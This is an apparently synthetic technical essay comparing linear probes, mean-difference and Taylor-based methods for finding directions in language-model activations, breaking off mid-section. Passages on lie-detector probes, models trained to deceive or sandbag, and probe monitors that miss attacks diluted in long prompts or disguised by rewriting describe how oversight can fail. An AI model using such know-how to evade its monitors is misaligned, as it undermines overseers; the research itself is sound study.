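# Linear probes compared with geometric and Taylor-based methods for finding behaviour-relevant directions in model activations

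## Reading a concept and changing an output along a direction

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their outputs, often look in these lists for a *direction*, a fixed combination of the numbers that tracks a concept such as positive sentiment, or along which a push changes a behaviour such as refusing a request. One broad approach is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a concept from the model's internal numbers. The other is to use gradient, Taylor or geometric methods, which examine how the output would change if those numbers moved. Both approaches produce a vector with the same number of entries, and researchers often use one kind of vector in place of the other.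 Mathematics can only partly determine whether this substitution is safe, so it also has to be tested by experiment.

### From a prompt to a probability

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a language model, uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then maps each token to a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and a stack of *layers* updates the vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a token position from earlier positions, never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, works on each position separately.

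The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*, h. Each layer computes an update from the activation and adds it back, so the vector at each position is a running total, called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

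After the last layer the model rescales the activation at the final position, here the one above "of", and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, the *logits* z, one per token. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so only the differences between logits matter. If "Rome" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" a logit of 9, "Rome" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. This is one reason researchers often choose a logit difference as their *output metric*, the single number whose change they study. Another reason, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is that most effects of changing an activation add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects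 near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The arithmetic above does not imply this. The hypothesis draws heavily on an older finding about word vectors, that the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed "male to female" vector.

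The linear representation hypothesis is a widely used assumption. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later, and found that many invoke the hypothesis to justify tools such as probes without testing it. Its strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples, such as transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to test because no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues would replace both forms with claims about one feature in one model, at one layer and on one dataset.

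Whether a model's representation looks linear can depend on which concept the probe is trained to read. Researchers trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white ones. With the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy at a middle layer of the same model rose to 99%.

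Researchers have called concepts "linear" in several senses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*: pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ along a common line, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. The last two matter to anyone who wants to find a direction and use it.

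### Reading vectors and displacements

To *read* a concept, one multiplies the activation by a vector w, coordinate by coordinate, and sums:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

To *write* one, one adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the size of the push. Both w and v are arrays of d numbers, so a researcher can train w as a probe and then use it as v without getting a software error. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are nonetheless different kinds of object. The displacement v is a step from one activation to another, while the reading vector w is a rule that turns an activation into a number, which mathematicians call a covector.

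The reading vector w and the displacement v transform differently when the coordinates change. In a toy example, the activation is h = (3, 1) and both w and v are (1, 1), so the score w·h is 4. If we halve the unit of the first coordinate and adjust the model's later weights to keep its outputs the same, the activation becomes (6, 1). The displacement becomes (2, 1), since it is a difference between two activations, but the reading vector must become (½, 1) to keep the score at 4. The two vectors now point in different directions, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. In general, when h becomes Ah for an invertible matrix A, v becomes Av and w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A.

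Park and colleagues point out that at the last layer, a model's probabilities depend only on inner products between the final activation and the unembedding vectors. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix and compensating in the unembedding vectors therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged for every text. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it does not favour the ordinary, Euclidean way of measuring lengths and angles.

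Converting a reading vector w into a displacement v therefore requires an *inner product*, a rule for measuring length and angle. If the matrix M represents this rule, then v = M⁻¹w. Under the Euclidean rule, M is the identity matrix and v equals w. Anyone who adds a probe's weights to an activation assumes this, usually without saying so. Park and colleagues prefer a rule that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to. Under some further assumptions, M is then the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how they spread across the vocabulary.

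Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its Euclidean geometry is a fact about that model. But they ask anyone who attributes such geometry to more than that single model to show first that it is stable across training runs. They also note that the architecture limits which changes of coordinates leave the outputs unchanged, and that these limits vary across the model. Still, the choice of a rule remains part of the claim. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the usual practice of adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch", and propose measuring the length of a step by how much it changes the model's output distribution.

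The two kinds of vector correspond to two empirical questions: which directions predict a label, and which directions change an output. Lee and colleagues describe the first as a question about how a representation forms, from the input up to the activation, and the second as one about how the model uses it, from the activation onwards. The answers can differ because a model may hold information that its later layers do not use, and a direction may change the output for reasons that have little to do with the label. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best direction for each purpose in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

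### Rates of change and distances between distributions

Methods that start from the output rest on a little calculus. Let m(h) be the output metric, say the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", as a function of one activation. The *gradient* collects the rates at which m changes with each coordinate:

∇m = (∂m/∂h₁, …, ∂m/∂h_d)

The product of the gradient with a displacement, ∇m·v, is the rate at which m changes as the activation moves along v. The gradient turns a displacement into a number, so it is also a reading vector. Calling it "the direction of steepest increase" assumes a way to measure the length of a step.

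A *Taylor expansion* uses such rates to predict the effect of a step of finite size:

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α ∇m·v + ½α² vᵀHv

The Hessian matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. A first-order estimate drops the last term. Suppose the metric is 3 and ∇m·v is −0.5. The first-order estimate is then 2 for α = 2 and 0 for α = 6, where "Rome" and "Paris" would tie. The estimate at 6 is less reliable because the layers in between are not linear and the gradient describes them only near the starting point.

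Where there are many outputs the *Jacobian* takes the gradient's place. For the logits it is the matrix

J = ∂z/∂h

with one row per vocabulary token, each row being the gradient of that token's logit. To first order, a step αv changes the whole list of logits by αJv.

Sometimes the interest lies in how far the entire prediction has moved, whichever tokens gained. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from a distribution P to a distribution Q:

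D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are equal. If P gives two tokens 90% and 10% and Q gives them 50% each, D(P‖Q) is about 0.37 and D(Q‖P) is about 0.51, so the order matters. To keep their comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker push along each direction only until the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions on unrelated sentences reaches a set amount. This way, no direction scores better merely because it disturbs the model more. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step size, and the pulled-back Fisher matrix gives the rate for every direction.

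### Steering, ablation and patching

Derivatives predict what a change would do. An intervention makes the change while the model runs and records the result.

*Steering* adds a scaled vector αv to an activation h. Its effect depends on the length of v as well as its direction, and can be erratic. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered a Llama 2 chat model on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and found some behaviours far more steerable than others. Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours badly, which would mean that the linear representation hypothesis fails for those behaviours.

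*Ablation* removes whatever an activation contains along a direction. With v scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The formula uses v to read an amount and then subtracts that amount of v. Using the same array for both steps makes the result depend on the choice of inner product. Only the direction of v matters, because the formula divides out its length.

*Activation patching* needs no direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version that runs the model three times. The first run uses a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), and the third repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the third run yields "Paris", the saved activation carried information that matters for the answer. A common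 score is based on the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and measures the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes. If the difference is −3 in the corrupted run, 5 in the clean run and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 3)/(5 + 3), or one half.

What one can conclude from a swap depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary to maintain it.

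Patching can also swap only the activation's component along the direction v. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with several candidate directions for sentiment. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the weights of a probe and the difference between the average positive and average negative activation had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, swapping along these two kinds of direction shifted the logit difference on template film reviews by 71% and 74%. A direction optimised for its effect on the output shifted it more, by 110%. On real review sentences, the optimised direction produced a 47% shift, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two.

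### Supervised, geometric and Taylor-based methods

Supervised methods need labelled examples. A probe fits w so that its score predicts the label, and a mean difference subtracts one class's average activation from the other's. Taylor-based methods need an output metric and its derivatives. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the results of many patches without running each one. Geometric methods use a measure of spread or distance. Some apply it to the activations, as in principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest spread. Others measure how much a step changes the output distribution.

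Some methods combine these approaches. Distributed alignment search, which produced the optimised sentiment direction, takes labelled pairs of prompts and uses gradients to find the direction along which patching changes the output most. The dual steering of Park, Nief and colleagues starts with an ordinary probe, then finds the change that reaches a given probe score with the least KL divergence. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, train "causal probes" on labels but restrict them to directions to which the output is sensitive, as measured by the Jacobian. Across four models, these probes improved median steering performance by 17 to 118% and lost only 3% in detecting the concept, so quite different reading vectors must be able to predict the same label almost equally well.

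## Linear probes and what their weights measure

Linear probes come from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and measured how accurately it classified images. They compared the probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Researchers now train the same kind of classifier on language model activations, usually to distinguish two classes, such as true and false statements.

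### From labelled texts to a weight vector

Linear probes are trained on labelled texts. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used about 10,000 film reviews, GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to factual questions, and 2,610 passages that experts had marked for harassment, violence and other restricted content. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%, and no factual question appeared in both parts.

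Training a probe also requires choosing which layers and tokens to take activations from. Tillman and Mossing saved activations at several evenly spaced layers. For each passage, they used either the last token's activation or each coordinate's largest value across all tokens. Averaging normalised activations over the whole passage worked much worse than using the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole text.

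Running the model once on each text then gives n pairs of an activation hᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 or 0. Logistic regression turns each activation into a probability,

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

and looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise the loss

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + ½λ‖w‖²

Only the first logarithm counts for a positive example, and only the second for a negative one. A positive example with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes contribute the most. Without the penalty, which is the last term, a probe that separates the training examples perfectly could always lower its loss by making w longer, and the fit would never converge. Tillman and Mossing got their best results from raw activations with a strong penalty (C = 0.001 in the usual software,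 where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength). The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and with the penalty there is exactly one best w.

The last step is to score texts that were not used to fit the probe. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor runs at one threshold, where probes with similar AUROCs can perform differently. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions for harmful intent in 12 small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A direction optimised for ranking reached a mean AUROC of 0.982, and a plain mean difference reached 0.975. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the optimised direction caught 80% of harmful prompts and the mean difference caught 71%.

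### What goes into the weights

At the minimum of the loss its derivative is zero, which gives

w = (1/λn) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

The weight vector w is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations. Each activation's coefficient is proportional to the probe's error on that example, with a positive sign for positive examples and a negative sign for negative ones. Examples that the probe classifies confidently and correctly contribute almost nothing. If the penalty is very strong, every pᵢ stays close to the average label and w points along the difference between the class means. As the penalty weakens, the examples that are hard to classify dominate the sum, and w shifts towards the direction that separates them. Leask and Al Moubayed found that a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations can replace a probe direction without loss of performance.

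The weights also depend on everything else that varies in the data. If a model represents an amount t of truth along (1, 0) and an amount f of some unrelated feature along (1, 1), the activation is (t + f, f). Its dot product with (1, 0) is t + f, which mixes the two features, while its dot product with (1, −1) is exactly t. The better probe is therefore 45 degrees away from truth's own direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this tilt as a deficiency of logistic regression for recovering a feature's own direction. According to a theorem in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular, although they must roughly align if both have lengths close to one.

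### What a high score establishes

A high held-out score shows that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts the label at that layer and position, for texts like those in the test set. Researchers then call the label *linearly decodable*. Linear decodability depends on how the information is arranged as well as whether it is present. Alain and Bengio explain that later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input image than earlier ones, but their probes did better in later layers because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

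The network need not have learned that arrangement. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network with random weights, and the probes' error on handwritten digits still fell from 8% at the input to 2% after the first few layers.

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Llorente-Saguer also probed models whose weights others had edited to stop them refusing requests. The probes detected harmful intent as well as before, to within 0.003 AUROC, even though the models no longer refused. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a similar gap in five models that reviewed Python code for vulnerabilities. Probes were right 72 to 77% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 49 to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

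A probe can find a concept even when the model has no separate representation of it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A linear probe along their sum scores red triangles highest, so a researcher could mistake it for a "red triangle" feature.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

With enough training examples, a flexible probe can learn a task from almost any representation that preserves the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a score comes from the probe itself by giving probes a second task with meaningless answers. The main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary got one of the 45 tags at random and kept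 it wherever it appeared. A probe can only solve this by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network with a hidden layer scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorised so well that this gain is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also got 71% of the random tags right, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty on the weights or fewer training examples could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably do so.

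Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify each word more easily from the first layer, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

That explanation also reveals a weakness in the measure. If an activation encodes which word it belongs to, a high score on the random tags partly reflects that information and not just the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a prompt-based probe. The probe got 74% of randomly assigned tags right, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

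Newer control tasks are tailored to the structure of the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information besides position.

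### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe cannot distinguish the intended concept from anything else that matches the labels, even something as trivial as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not, so checking the last character would have separated the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. Where such cues cannot be removed, a fair test compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the cues. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, makes this comparison for a probe with a peak score of 0.97 and finds that the probe beats the surface-feature classifier by 17 points.

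Truth is harder to probe for. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes could fail on sentences as simple as a negation.

The most thorough test so far is by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier linear probes for lies and deception separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came after a role-play prompt and every true one after the ordinary prompt, so a probe could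 separate them by detecting the prompt alone. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others barely changed.

The researchers suspected that many probes were detecting whether an answer obeyed instructions. To check, they asked questions such as "What is 7+6?", requested the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All the earlier probes except one ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, and that one tended to rank answers backwards on the other tests. The probe with the largest training set, nearly 130,000 responses, scored lowest, so more data of the same kind did not help.

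Von Klinski and colleagues got better results by training a new probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer coincided with telling the truth. The new probe reached 0.98 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. It also scored 1.00 on the brackets test, but that is weaker evidence because they had designed the training data with such tests in mind. They expect other confounds remain. In Gemma 4, an older probe passed all their tests for specific confounds almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 on the role-play answers.

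In the extreme case, two labels agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a small game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned either. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is one minus its AUROC for the other. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the task calls for.

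A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not hidden or lost the truth. This probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, and it may only be reading a stored copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

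### Probing without labels

*Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a linear probe without any labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe how it works. Each statement appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the probe gives the two versions the scores p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for the pair is

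(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. Scoring everything 0.5 would also minimise this term, so the second term is small only when one of the two scores is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Truth fits this pattern, but so does any other property that flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so the method may find one of those instead. Sadiekh and colleagues tested the method on matched harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made the scores worse only in models that had treated opposite statements consistently, which suggests that the probes in those models did respond to negation.

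### Many directions for one label

Activations usually have thousands of coordinates, and probe datasets often have fewer examples than that. A perfect fit to the training data is then meaningless. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, setting w·hᵢ + b to a chosen value for every prompt means solving 200 equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations are affinely dependent, this is possible for any labels, even random ones, and the solutions form a 3,897-dimensional space. Alain and Bengio warned early on that such a probe measures nothing, and suggested reducing the number of coordinates. The penalty selects one solution with small weights, and only held-out data can show whether it captures a real pattern. It often does. For example, Llorente-Saguer's 200 prompts were enough to detect harmful requests from datasets not used in the fit.

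Even with plenty of data, very different weight vectors can give nearly the same scores. Suppose the two classes sit at +1 and −1 on the first coordinate, and the second coordinate only varies between −0.01 and 0.01. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) are 84 degrees apart, but both separate the classes perfectly because the second coordinate changes any score by at most 0.1. Real activations have many directions with little variation, and how much weight a probe gives them depends on the regularisation penalty, the scaling of the activations and chance.

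A probe and a mean difference almost coincided in the earlier example of sentiment in GPT-2 small, but this does not always happen. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compares a mean difference, a covariance-corrected mean difference, and logistic regression. All three separated the classes cleanly, but the average cosine similarity was 0.02 between the two mean differences, 0.07 between the uncorrected one and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the corrected one and logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. A probe's direction can also depend on the random seed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies small networks that solve puzzles, found several probes for maze-solving that were 78 to 85% accurate but had unstable directions.

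Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that much of the variation comes from how researchers collect the activations. At the same layer, the harm direction found by taking the largest value over all tokens was about 73 degrees from the one found at the last token, yet each direction worked well on the other's activations, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. When the collection method stayed the same, the signal was much more concentrated. After Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction and fitted a new one, the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.60.

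### Scores on new kinds of data

Directions that classify the training texts the same way can classify other texts differently, so a probe's accuracy may fall when the texts change. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was either honest or deceptive, then tested it on three other datasets. Two involved insider trading and the third involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

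| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test data's own type |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the information was linearly decodable in all three cases, so the probe trained on role-play data had found the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 principal components and looked for a subset on which a probe trained on role-play data would transfer to the new datasets. Using labels from those datasets, they found subsets of 8 to 15 components that did nearly as well as the right-hand column. The components with the largest weights in the original probe did not transfer and seemed to encode surface features of the role-play texts, so a large weight is poor evidence that a component encodes the concept. Yoo and Skapars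 also had a language model describe each component and choose those that sounded general. This raised the score to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

A probe's performance also depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the system prompt used in training, more than to the choice of layer or dataset. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.03, compared with 0.11 for choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results.

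Some probes do generalise. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes only on falsehoods about the context and tests them on falsehoods about the model itself. All four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. On models trained to deny a hidden goal, the median AUROC was about 0.91. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and reading the logits of its reply worked equally well there.

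### Probes as monitors

Companies want probes mainly because they need little compute. A model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one dot product per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) therefore counts no compute for the activations, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the probe's compute at about a millionth of what a separate language model would need to read the same text.

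In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe whose score is averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts. When the researchers hid attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens of ordinary code, it missed 99%, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over so many harmless ones. A probe that scores short windows of text and takes the highest result missed 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. It still missed 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise the attack, compared with 21% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash monitor. The best arrangement sent the 8% of cases where the probe's score was inconclusive to the Flash monitor, and made fewer errors than either alone. Google DeepMind has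 since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

Newer probes can outperform language-model monitors on some tasks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, mostly from AI agents. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6%. At low false-alarm rates, language-model monitors were still better on single requests without a long conversation around them.

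The window-based probe and the one by Alfano and colleagues both pass activations through a small neural network, and the second also carries a memory from token to token. As a result, neither reduces to a single vector w that a researcher could add to an activation or compare with a gradient. This limits their use for finding directions but does not matter for detection. For detection, it also helps that a probe needs no output metric, because it is hard to say which tokens' logits would show that a long conversation is drifting towards a cyberattack.

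## Mean differences and the effect of covariance

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled activations is the mean difference:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations on texts with and without the concept. Computing the mean difference requires the same labels as training a probe, but no loss function, penalty or random seed. According to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), it is the most common way to build a steering vector for a language model.

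### From two averages to a steering vector

An early version, *activation addition*, used only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the method runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the result at one token position while the model generates text. Its successor, *contrastive activation addition*, averages the differences in last-token activations across many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position.

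Averaging helps because any two prompts differ in many ways besides the concept. Suppose the activations of pair i differ by c + eᵢ, where c is common to all pairs and eᵢ is specific to pair i. If the eᵢ are independent and have mean zero, averaging over 100 pairs leaves c unchanged and shrinks the eᵢ term to about a tenth of its usual size. The texts need not come in pairs, since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. But *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that pairs with shared content are safer, because that content cancels in the subtraction.

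Some concepts, such as the style of fantasy stories, have no obvious opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtract the average activation on general text from the average on fantasy stories. Activations in language models are not centred on zero, so the plain average for fantasy mostly contains an offset that all texts share. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for this plain average were "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", and they were the same for science fiction and sport. After the subtraction, the top tokens for fantasy were "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Jorgensen and colleagues also used such vectors in GPT-J-6B to trigger simple tasks like naming a country's capital. Subtracting the offset raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, though it did not help at every layer.

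### Dividing by the spread within a class

The mean difference ignores how widely the examples of one class scatter, and a detector cannot afford to. Two classes may lie far apart on average along some direction and still overlap, if each is very spread out along it. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936 to look for the direction w that makes this ratio as large as possible:

J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

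The numerator is the squared gap between the two classes' average scores. The denominator is the variance of the scores within a class, with Σ the within-class covariance. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

(wᵀΣw) Δμ = (w·Δμ) Σw

Both brackets are plain numbers, so Σw must point along Δμ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ leaves the *Fisher discriminant*:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

In coordinates where the within-class variation is uncorrelated, the discriminant's Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate of the mean difference by the within-class variance along that axis. If the class means differ by 1 along two axes, with a variance of 100 on the first and 1 on the second, the mean difference weights both axes equally, while the discriminant puts 100 times as much weight on the second. The best detector therefore gives relatively more weight than the mean difference does to directions with little within-class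 variation, where even a small gap between the classes is reliable. If the variance is the same in every direction, the two vectors point in the same direction.

Sadeghi and Becker note that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the discriminant, and a logistic-regression probe would find the same direction given unlimited data. In practice, Σ has thousands of rows and has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates, so researchers usually add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. This also pulls the discriminant towards the mean difference. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that the discriminant and the mean difference become strongly correlated if the variance across directions was not extremely uneven to begin with.

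*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) derives the discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, from Fisher's ratio and uses it as a steering vector for truthful reasoning. However, nothing above implies that the discriminant is a good direction for steering.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings to tell two mental states apart and read the large weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this interpretation can be badly wrong, and gave the example of a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut.

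They distinguish two vectors that belong to the same signal s. The *pattern* a describes how the signal shows up in the recorded data x, and the *filter* w describes how to combine the data to get an estimate ŝ of the signal back:

x = a s + noise,  ŝ = w·x

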